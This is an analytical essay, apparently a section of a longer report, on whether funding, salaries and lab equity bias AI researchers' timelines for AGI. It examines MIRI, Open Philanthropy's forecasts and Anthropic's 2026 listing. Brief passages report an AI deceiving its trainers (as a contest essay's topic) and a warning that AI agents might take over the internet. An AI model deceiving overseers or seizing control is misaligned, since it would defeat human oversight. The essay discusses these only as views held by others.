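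MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3,409,437, a little over half its target. Individual supporters gave $1,802,437, and the rest was a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on risks to humanity's survival. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it was nonetheless the organisation's largest fundraiser, and further large donations helped to roughly triple its reserves.

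MIRI's income peaked in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, even though forecasts shortened afterwards. Its public appeal fell well short in 2025, when short timelines were getting a great deal of attention. This is only weak evidence against a simple link between shorter timelines and donations, because a few rich donors can outweigh every other influence on a charity of this size, MIRI had changed its work in the meantime, and the gifts that followed the appeal fit Taylor's theory better than the appeal itself did.

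Donors also had to take some of MIRI's work on trust. In the discussion of the 2025 appeal, one donor asked for a cost breakdown of the projects that were safe to describe, and for whatever MIRI could share about the dangerous ones, such as the hours spent on them. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation had for years kept its research private by default because it feared speeding up AI, but said this wasn't the reason it hadn't published a full list of outputs and budgets.

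Financial reserves affect the incentive too. An organisation that can go six years without a fundraising appeal has no immediate need to alarm donors. The pressure should be stronger on small groups and individual researchers who live from one grant to the next.

### What researchers could earn elsewhere

A critic in an online argument about MIRI's motives said Yudkowsky earned $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and suggested that both would lose their jobs if they announced that the risk of extinction was low. Their defenders didn't dispute the figures. One replied that a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses dangerous abilities in its models, starts at $310,000 to $460,000 and probably gets about another $500,000 in shares. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays senior researchers up to $450,000.

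Soares was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI, and he could probably earn more by going back to the industry. That limits how much he gains by continuing to believe in the danger. A co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to speed up AI, called the claim that money had meaningfully influenced Yudkowsky's views on AI risk "very weak". His judgment is somewhat more credible because he was defending an opponent, but he was also answering the same accusation about himself.

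But the comparison with AI companies doesn't remove the incentive entirely. Those jobs also depend on people believing that AI is very important, so a researcher who moved from MIRI to OpenAI would have little reason to lengthen her timeline. A better comparison is with what she could earn if she decided that AGI was fifty years away. A good programmer would do well anywhere in the software industry. Someone who has spent ten years organising AI safety conferences or writing about AI strategy may have fewer options. Another participant in the argument noted that safety salaries are very high compared with those in academic research or other charitable work. The financial pressure should therefore be greatest on people whose skills are hardest to use outside the field, who aren't always the highest paid.

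At least one donor seems to have worried about this. Yudkowsky says that he received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his MIRI salary, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He adds that he has sharply changed MIRI's mission twice without losing his job. In 2001 he told its main financial supporter, who had been paying for a direct attempt to build advanced AI, that making it safe might need separate work. Later, MIRI turned from research to warning the public. Both changes are evidence that he will tell donors things they didn't expect to hear, but each time he told them that the problem was harder than they had thought, and he has never had to tell them that it was less urgent.

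### Has funding changed anyone's stated date?

There is very little direct evidence that incentives bias safety researchers toward short timelines. Taylor argues from incentives and gives no example of a researcher who changed a forecast to please a donor. MIRI's accounts show that it has depended on people who worry about AI, but that would be true whether or not its staff were biased. A better test would compare the timelines researchers gave in grant applications with those they gave in anonymous surveys, or compare the same researchers' timelines before and after they won funding. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

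The clearest gap between a publicised date and a private belief comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin says that at publication its writers expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in the story. He thinks that year's excitement ran slightly ahead of what people actually believed. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity where he works, made a video about the scenario that reached a very large audience. The earlier date may have helped the story spread, but a scenario can describe an early possibility without being its writers' median forecast, and nothing in Wiblin's account suggests that they chose the date to raise money.

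## Did Open Philanthropy's money shape the forecasts it commissioned?

Open Philanthropy has funded much of the research on AI safety, and its staff wrote some of the best-known forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. They published the inputs to these forecasts, so outsiders can check some of those inputs against what happened next.

Open Philanthropy's decision to fund AI work came before the forecasts. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and used that figure to argue for making AI a priority. In 2019 the organisation was setting up a team to investigate the beliefs behind its priorities. Joe Carlsmith joined that year and eventually led the team. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalls an early summary of the team's hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Five of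 Open Philanthropy's reports bear on timelines.

| Author and date | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| David Roodman, June 2020 | Fitted a growth curve to estimates of world output over 12,000 years | Output grows without limit by about 2047 |
| Joe Carlsmith, September 2020 | Compared several ways of estimating how much computing the brain does | $10^{15}$ operations per second are probably enough to match it, given the right software |
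| Ajeya Cotra, September 2020 | Estimated how much computing it takes to train transformative AI and when someone could afford it | 50% chance by about 2050 |
| Tom Davidson, March 2021 | Treated AGI like other ambitious research goals, ignoring how AI works | 8% chance by 2036 |
| Tom Davidson, 2023 | Extended Cotra's model so that AI speeds up AI research | 50% chance by 2043 |

Roodman took his model's infinite output as a sign that growth could speed up sharply, not as a literal prediction. His equations contain no AI, so they don't date its arrival. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't either, but Cotra needed it for her forecast.

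Davidson's 2021 report shows that a forecaster can estimate the chance of AGI from few assumptions. Suppose researchers began trying to build AGI in 1956 with a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, and each year of failure slightly lowers the chance for the next. After 64 years without success, the chance of success in the next 16 is about 4%. Davidson's central figure was 8% because he also allowed for growth in the number of researchers and the amount of computing. Both figures depend heavily on the 1 in 300 starting chance, which is a judgement about how AGI compares with other ambitious goals.

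### How biological anchors works

Cotra's method, known as biological anchors, had far more influence. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the techniques of 2020. Nobody had built such a system, so she looked for clues in biology and gave each one a weight.

The simplest hypothesis starts from the computation a human brain performs during childhood. A brain that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for about 30 years, or a billion seconds, performs $10^{24}$ operations. Cotra's median for this hypothesis was higher, at $10^{28}$, largely because she expected human inventions to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Three other hypotheses assume a network about the size of the brain and differ in its "horizon", meaning how long it must act before its performance can be judged. Training takes far more computation when tasks last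 years rather than seconds.

The last two columns of the table below aren't Cotra's. They start from the roughly $10^{23}$ operations that trained GPT-3, the most advanced AI in 2020, and multiply by a constant factor every year:

$$\text{years to wait} = \frac{\log(\text{computation needed} \div \text{computation available})}{\log(\text{yearly growth factor})}$$

| Hypothesis | Cotra's weight | Operations needed | Date at 3.6× a year | Date at 10.7× a year |
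|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing done by one brain while growing up | 5% | $10^{28}$ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 20% | $10^{31}$ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 30% | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 15% | $10^{38}$ | 2047 | 2035 |
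| Computing done by all animal brains during evolution | 10% | $10^{41}$ | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. The midpoint of her weights falls on the medium-horizon network, which the simplified formula puts in 2041 at the slower growth rate. Her own median was about ten years later, mainly because she expected spending growth to slow and algorithmic improvements to run out.

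Cotra expected the effective computation available for training to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year as companies spent more, each dollar bought more computing, and better algorithms got more out of the same computing. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) gives the actual factor as 10.7. Alexander took that figure from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used measurements from Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy also funds.

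Cotra forecast spending and hardware prices well. Her large mistake was underestimating algorithmic gains, which she expected to be about 30% a year and were actually about 200%. Correcting only that number moves the medium-horizon date in the table from 2041 to 2032. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's 2023 model, the model's median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her main source, a study of image recognition, found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. She assumed that the computation needed for transformative AI would halve more slowly, every two to three and a half years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a goal nobody has reached.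 She added that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction. In the simplified formula, her adjustment delays the medium-horizon date by three to four years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked him why, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. A funder's preferences could certainly have influenced inputs this loosely constrained. Testing whether they did requires checking whether those inputs favor shorter or longer timelines.

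### Cotra's revisions

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to bring about transformative AI, and that short-horizon training was more likely to work than she had assumed. In a dialogue published in November 2023, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs. That isn't quite the same event as transformative AI. Around then she began funding tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and she later recalled expecting AI to max out those tests during 2026.

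Cotra moved her date by a decade in her 2022 revision, within two years of the original forecast. ChatGPT had not come out yet, and AI Impacts' survey of published researchers that year still gave a median of 2059, so she wasn't simply following respectable opinion. The revision is useful evidence against a motive suggested by a commenter on Alexander's retrospective, who thought social pressure had more or less fixed the conclusion in advance and that, had Cotra used a higher figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date.

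### A forecast that justified the grants?

Open Philanthropy's critics have good reason to be suspicious. The organization had already committed itself to AI when it asked its employees to examine the beliefs behind that commitment. If the employees had concluded that transformative AI was at least a century away, they would have embarrassed their employer and perhaps ended their own project.

The results don't look biased towards justifying the grants. Karnofsky had relied on a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. Davidson's estimate was slightly lower, at 8%, although it was for AGI. Cotra adjusted the most speculative input to her model towards a later date, and Alexander notes that she also made a few smaller errors, all of which pushed her forecast later. A motive to find short timelines should have produced errors in the opposite direction.

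However, while this test can rule out a strong preference for ever-shorter timelines, it can't rule out a reluctance to publish a number so late that it would undermine the whole programme. A 10% chance within 20 years may be enough to justify a foundation's spending on AI safety, even if the median is later than 2030. Once a forecast met that threshold, staff had little reason to push the date any earlier.

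### Yudkowsky's opposite charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (December 2025) argued the reverse, that Open Philanthropy had settled on a median of about 30 years, that leaders who disagreed mostly expected AI even later, and that these beliefs controlled funding and crowded out better ones. He recalled staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on roughly this view. Later in the discussion he called the estimates "ultimately self-serving", saying it was harder than Open Philanthropy realised to form beliefs that aren't influenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends". He didn't doubt that its staff were sincere.

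A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* described how a funder could shape a forecast without anyone cheating. In the commenter's account, a bureaucracy can order a 169-page report full of graphs and equations, and will somehow choose an author who sincerely reaches a conclusion that "doesn't shock the bureaucracy". In 2020, a median forecast of 2050 sounded serious to outsiders, who would have found 2030 eccentric.

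Yudkowsky has an interest of his own, since MIRI wanted Open Philanthropy's money and he had publicly criticised biological anchors in 2021. He did ask insiders to prove him wrong, but his standard was demanding. He wanted evidence that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding or had Open Philanthropy's reputation behind their views, not just that Open Philanthropy had tolerated internal disagreement.

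The longest reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* came from a researcher who had worked at CHAI, an AI safety centre in Berkeley that Open Philanthropy funded. The researcher accepted that in 2020 the organisation's view was something like a 30-year median, but denied that it had tried to promote that view, saying that its other reports supported different conclusions and that it funded plenty of work aimed at much earlier dates. The researcher also remembered being frustrated when someone from Open Philanthropy refused to say what they believed because they didn't want grantees to "overfit" to the funder's opinions.

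That is direct evidence that Open Philanthropy worried about influencing its grantees and tried to prevent it. It doesn't show that this worked, since grantees could still read Cotra's report. But in a discussion of Davidson's 2023 model, another commenter had the impression that Open Philanthropy's timelines were two to three times longer than the median safety researcher's. If that's right, the researchers hadn't adopted their main funder's timelines.

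Davidson's 2023 model mattered in the dispute because it implied shorter timelines and came out two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic could say that Open Philanthropy held it back until short timelines became respectable. An engineer who worked on the model replied that the basic argument and a working spreadsheet had existed since at least December 2021. By the engineer's account, Davidson then spent a year adding features, collecting feedback and checking the results, and had an essentially final version well before ChatGPT's release. The CHAI researcher added that Open Philanthropy's big reports normally took more than a year, with a slow round of expert review at the end. The engineer's account is the best evidence in the thread against the claim that the organisation wouldn't support work pointing to earlier dates, although it comes from someone who helped build the model.

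Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which about two people who were close to Open Philanthropy or advised it said they wanted to take short timelines seriously, but insisted on secrecy. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get into without also concluding that it was dangerous. If this memory is accurate, the organisation's circle was more concerned about short timelines than the public record from that period shows, and had a reason for discretion that had little to do with pleasing a donor.

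Some who replied questioned whether Cotra's forecast was wrong. She had defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, or 20 to 30% a year. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, thought 2050 was still a reasonable median for such an extreme change, and his own was around 2045. He has a point about the date, since nobody can yet tell whether it is right. But her figure for algorithms was much too low, whatever happens to the economy.

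Yudkowsky's account of the pressure is plausible, and Cotra's error was in the direction he would predict. But an honest forecaster with little time might also draw a low estimate from one study of image recognition. Nobody in the thread reported that a manager asked for a later date or that a draft's conclusion changed after review.

### Who won the 2023 contest?

As further evidence, Yudkowsky said that when Open Philanthropy ran a contest to challenge its views, it gave all the money to critics who argued for longer timelines and lower risk. This claim is easier to check. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays that might change the organisation's mind about the chance of AGI by 2043 or the danger if AGI came. The judges received 135 entries and chose six winners.

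| Winner | Prize | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution gives no reason to expect AI to become dangerous in a sudden leap |
| David Wheaton | $37,500 | AI is very unlikely to deceive its trainers by default |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparable past events can give a starting estimate of the risk |
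| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Allowing for uncertainty in each step lowers the typical estimate of risk |

Yudkowsky was broadly right. None of the six essays argued for shorter timelines or greater danger. But only Halperin and his colleagues wrote mainly about timelines, and they received $50,000 of the $225,000. They argued that people who expected either enormous wealth or extinction would save less, which would push up long-term interest rates, and that rates hadn't risen that way. Cohen's essay also fits Yudkowsky's description only loosely, since someone can think one training method is safe and still worry about the others.

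In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) also announced a separate $75,000 prize for the write-up of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters had been less worried about AI than Open Philanthropy was. He called the write-up the best recent challenge to the organisation's views. One reader thought the winning essays suggested that Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI, and asked how far its views had moved. Schukraft answered that the essays hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". He wrote that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own position, so it wasn't surprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges.

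His answer is only half convincing. The judges' own estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, so a strong case for 80% would have challenged them as much as a case for 2%. Marius Hobbhahn entered an essay arguing that Cotra's model, properly adjusted, gave shorter timelines, but he won no prize. Alexander credits him with correctly guessing that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

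But Ted Sanders and a co-author didn't win either, and their essay, which *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists as "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", argued for the latest dates of all. If the judges had simply wanted long timelines, it would have been an obvious choice. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 135 entries, and if most of them were sceptical, six sceptical winners would be less remarkable. The contest does weaken the idea that Open Philanthropy paid people to tell it that AI was close, because its largest prizes for outside argument went to people who said it was worrying too much.

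### Friends, family and shares

Open Philanthropy has extensive personal ties to the AI industry and disclosed the early ones itself. In 2016 Karnofsky said the technical advisers he had talked to most about AI were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all of them close friends. He warned that they were early in their careers and didn't represent the field, and that relying on them too heavily was risky. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.

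In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. The grant notice disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI while also advising Open Philanthropy, and that both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Daniela later married Karnofsky and became Anthropic's president, and he joined the company in 2025. Carlsmith left for Anthropic the same year. In his farewell post he acknowledged that equity could distort his views, and said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to have the shares lose value.

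Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. An early date for AGI would tend to raise the value of his stake, though he has reportedly moved much of it into a non-profit vehicle.

The order of events limits what these conflicts can explain. Roodman, Carlsmith and Cotra published in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and Davidson's first report came out two months before Anthropic announced its funding round. Only Davidson's 2023 model came later. It gave a shorter timeline than Cotra's, but it did so because of an explicit feedback loop that readers can switch off.

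Personal ties are a more plausible source of bias than shareholding, because they existed from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions that Christiano was also Cotra's fiancé at the time and helped her with the report. For the disputed input, Cotra relied on Christiano's reading of an older study of algorithms, which she hadn't examined in detail. He took it to show that the computation needed for a task halves every 13 to 36 months. That range is mostly slower than the image-recognition figure, so the adviser with the closest ties to the industry gave her a reason to push the date back.

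### Where influence could have entered

A funder can influence a forecast without changing the final number. The evidence is much better for some routes than for others, and strongest for the choice of question. Open Philanthropy's grants depended on whether AI would come soon, advance fast and turn out badly, so it asked about those things. These questions directed attention towards AI but did not fix the date, and the same research programme produced both an 8% chance by 2036 and a median of 2043.

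The choice of authors is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy employed them, and people who apply to work on AI forecasting there presumably already find the subject important. Carlsmith says the team wanted a thoughtful outsider who distrusted its staff to be able to follow the reasoning, and "either to be persuaded" or to say where it went wrong. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher formerly at Oxford, conceded in Yudkowsky's thread that working at a big funder was somewhat "confounding" for the authors, but thought it mattered more that someone had published arguments in such detail. Neither man is disinterested, but Crox could find the faulty input five years later only because Cotra had published it.

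The CHAI researcher recalled that Nate Soares of MIRI was among the expert reviewers of Carlsmith's later report on the risk from power-seeking AI. If so, Open Philanthropy sought comments from at least one person who thought the danger far greater than Carlsmith did. The largest gap in the evidence is the work Open Philanthropy chose not to publish. The 2018 talk suggests that people around the organization kept some short timelines private, and outsiders can't know whether staff abandoned any reports.

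### How the dates compare with other forecasts

If Open Philanthropy's position distorted its forecasts, they should stand apart from those that other people made at about the same time.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Published AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2017 | Eight staff of the Future of Humanity Institute | AGI | 2034 |
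| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| 2022 | Published AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2059 |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | About 2040 |
| 2023 | Davidson's model | AGI | 2043 |
| 2023 | Published AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |

The researchers' dates come from AI Impacts' surveys. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, collected the 2017 figures by asking colleagues to draw their forecasts without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord published them in reply to Yudkowsky, who had accused "Oxford EAs" of sharing Open Philanthropy's long timelines. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered that people around Open Philanthropy also generally expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

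The forecasts cover different events, and the comparisons aren't fully independent because Open Philanthropy funded both AI Impacts and the Future of Humanity Institute. Still, its staff consistently gave earlier dates than published AI researchers and, in 2020, a much later one than most of Ord's colleagues. Critics who compare the staff with published researchers think the funder exaggerated the urgency, while Yudkowsky compares them with people who already expected AI soon and thinks it understated the urgency. By 2023 the published researchers' median had moved to within four years of Davidson's. Most of that shift came in a single year, and Open Philanthropy's staff had been closer to the new date all along.

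## Does holding equity push lab employees toward short timelines?

Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic own part of their company, which gives them a more direct financial interest in AI than any charity or foundation has. Much of their pay comes as shares or options, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. While a company is private, staff can usually turn these into cash only through a tender offer, an organised sale at an agreed price.

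### How much the shares are worth

The OpenAI figures below come from Mint, which relied on unnamed sources for the 2026 buyback. The figures for Anthropic's first two sales come from Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026), and the figures for its listing come from IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

| Company | Date | Event | Company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Staff sold $6.6 billion of shares | $500 billion |
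| OpenAI | August 2026 | The company bought back about $7 billion of shares from staff | $852 billion |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | First buyback | $58 billion |
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | Tender offer in which many staff kept their shares | $350 billion |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Stock-market listing at $83 a share | About $1.5 trillion |

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, and the company raised about $81 billion, more than in any previous listing by any company. OpenAI is still private. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Investors in a recent private round valued it at $1.3 trillion.

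At the listing price, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in shares, an average of $44 million each. A few very large holdings raise that average. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 2,800 employees, just over half, have more than $10 million, so the typical stake is probably a little above that. Sacra, a research firm, gives a lower estimate, that roughly 2,800 current and former employees already fully own at least $1 million in shares. Both firms rely on models because Anthropic doesn't disclose individual holdings. Even on the lower estimate, a large part of the staff holds shares worth more than most people earn in decades.

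### What a high share price depends on

A share's price depends on what investors expect the company to earn, and a company can earn a great deal without building AGI. Anthropic's main business is software that writes code. Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to reach $53 billion in 2026, and the listing price valued the company at about 28 times that amount, so buyers were paying mostly for growth that hasn't happened yet.

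Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports that Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on the listing, projects Anthropic's 2030 revenue at $636 billion, while William Blair, a bank that didn't work on it, projects $414 billion. The bank with a stake in the listing forecasts about 50% more revenue, the same pattern of optimism that Michaely and Womack found among analysts in the 1990s. A single pair of forecasts can't show that the stake caused the difference, and both banks expect enormous growth.

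AGI could help Anthropic reach those figures, but it could also hurt shareholders. A rival might build it first, several companies might build it at once and undercut one another's prices, or a government might take control of it. An employee who thinks only of her shares should want investors to expect high revenue for Anthropic in particular. She has less reason to care whether they expect AGI in 2029 or 2039, except that many investors presumably assume early AGI would mean high revenue for the company.

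A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose an AI company would be worth $2 trillion if AI advances fast over the next few years and $0.8 trillion if it advances slowly. If investors think these outcomes are equally likely, they will value the company at $1.4 trillion. Maya, an engineer at the company, owns $4 million of its shares. If investors raise their estimate of the chance of fast progress from 50% to 60%, the company's value rises to $1.52 trillion and Maya gains about $340,000.

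Maya can do very little to make investors more confident. If she wrote a widely read post that raised their confidence by a thousandth of a percentage point, she would gain $34. A founder could gain far more. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, puts the fortune of each of Anthropic's seven co-founders at about $19.9 billion. Someone with $20 billion in Maya's company who raised investors' confidence by a tenth of a percentage point would gain $17 million. If anyone at a lab exaggerates for money, it is therefore much more likely to be an executive than an engineer.

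Motivated reasoning could still affect Maya, because it doesn't require her to influence anyone. Her $4 million becomes $5.7 million if progress is fast, and she may prefer to believe in the future in which she is richer. But a mistaken belief could lose her money. If she talks herself into a 70% chance of fast progress, she will value the shares at 17% more than their price and keep them all. If progress then turns out to be slow, she will be left with $2.3 million. Equity gives her a reason to hope for fast progress and also a reason to find out whether it is coming, and we can't tell from theory alone which affects her forecast more.

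### The AGI clause

One contract did have commercial terms that depended on AGI itself. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology didn't cover AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached it. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could have kept its most valuable technology from Microsoft, its largest backer, by announcing that it had built such a system. In 2023 the two companies reportedly also agreed to define AGI financially, as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit.

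OpenAI therefore had an interest in an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft in a late one. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". That view suited Microsoft, though he may well have been right.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if they counted as AGI. Before then, OpenAI's board could declare AGI on its own but never did. That is some evidence of restraint, although a doubtful declaration would probably have led to a lawsuit against Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's computing.

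The clause affects how to read OpenAI's statements about AGI from those years. It gave OpenAI a reason to set a low bar for calling something AGI, and someone with a low bar will predict AGI sooner without being any more optimistic about the technology. It gave OpenAI much less reason to predict AGI years in advance, because a prediction triggered nothing in the contract.

### Do warnings help the share price?

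Lab employees who expect AGI soon often say that it will be dangerous, and critics suspect that this is advertising, because a technology that could end the world must be powerful. Anthropic's listing gives this suspicion some support. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages covered risks of all kinds, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. In September, Dario Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Investors nevertheless asked for several times as many shares as Anthropic was selling.

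These warnings didn't deter buyers, but that isn't evidence that they attracted them. Anthropic earned $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and growth like that would draw investors even if the company never mentioned extinction. A prospectus is also a poor guide to what a company wants people to believe. Jay Ritter, an expert on listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, and one that leaves out a danger it knows about can face lawsuits later.

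Warnings can also lower the share price by encouraging regulation. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident involving any advanced AI, even another company's, could lead to stricter rules and harm its business. Suppose that talk of fast and dangerous progress makes investors in Maya's company 10 percentage points more confident of fast progress, but also builds support for a law that would halve the company's value. If the law had no chance of passing before, shareholders would lose money overall once its chance reached about 16%. The most profitable message would be that AI is advancing fast and is safe, which isn't what Amodei says.

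Many employees have publicly asked for measures that could slow their companies' growth. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at the leading labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, describes two Anthropic researchers who spoke out in September, while the company was preparing to go public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

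Senior staff generally own more shares, so Marks's remark, if accurate, could mean that money makes people believe in powerful AI. But senior staff have also usually worked on AI longer and seen more of it, which could explain their belief instead. The warnings fit the financial explanation badly, because a shareholder who wanted to advertise AI's power could do so without announcing that the company doesn't know how to control it.

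### Bets inside Google

The closest measured parallel comes from Google, which began running internal prediction markets in 2005. Employees bet play money on questions such as whether a project would finish on time or how many people would use a product, and could exchange that money for a chance at prizes. Each contract paid out only if a particular outcome happened, so its price showed how likely traders thought that outcome was. If contracts priced at 60% of their payout pay out about 60% of the time, the traders have no overall bias.

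Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz compared prices in Google's internal prediction markets with what later happened, using trades by more than a thousand employees. Outcomes that were good for Google happened less often than the prices implied. Newly hired employees tended to bet on the optimistic side, and the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. Good news about the company could raise both the share price and the traders' expectations, but it doesn't readily explain why those expectations rose too high.

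The link between optimism and the share price is consistent with owning shares making people optimistic, but the finding that new employees were more optimistic is evidence against that explanation. People who joined before Google listed its shares in 2004 generally had far larger gains than those who joined later, so they should have been the most optimistic if the bias depended on the size of the stake. New recruits' enthusiasm, or employees being in a better mood when the shares are up, would explain the results at least as well.

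In a 2015 paper, Cowgill and Zitzewitz added data from the carmaker Ford and an unnamed third company. The most notable flaw they found was the optimism in Google's markets, but it shrank over time. Traders with more experience and better records bet against it, and less skilled traders dropped out. The markets still improved on the forecasts of the companies' own experts, cutting the average squared error by as much as 25%.

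The finding most relevant to AI timelines is that Google's employees were too optimistic about their own company's projects. An AI researcher with the same bias would expect her lab's next model to arrive sooner and do more than it will. Google's traders learned from their losses within months, but people who forecast AGI in 2030 can't learn from their errors that quickly. Lab staff get quick feedback on smaller questions, such as how well next quarter's model will score on a test, so a bias about near-term progress should shrink with experience, while a bias about how far away AGI is could last much longer.

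### What keeping or selling shares reveals

Anthropic staff who kept their shares instead of selling them in the early 2026 share sale gained from doing so. The company's value rose more than fourfold between that sale and its listing, although each share rose by less because Anthropic issued new ones in the meantime. OpenAI's staff also sold less than they could have in October 2025, when the company authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion and they sold $6.6 billion. People who keep shares they could sell probably believe in their company, which counts against the idea that many lab employees privately think AI is overhyped.

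Employees who keep their shares believe in the share price, which doesn't require believing that AGI is near. An employee who expects AGI in 2060 but thinks coding software will sell well until then should keep her shares. Another who expects AGI in 2028 and fears that it will kill everyone might sell at once to spend the money before then. Most people who sell probably have ordinary reasons, such as buying a house or not wanting all their savings in one company.

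Anthropic also gives its staff a reason to keep shares that is unrelated to forecasts. Staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for every one they give, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Later recruits get a smaller match. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but this doesn't remove their conflict of interest, because donors who care about their causes still want the shares to be worth as much as possible.

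Share sales will be harder to interpret now that Anthropic has listed. Employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. After that, most of them will have to set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many will have to wait 60 days between making such a plan and selling, so their sales will show at best what they thought two months earlier.

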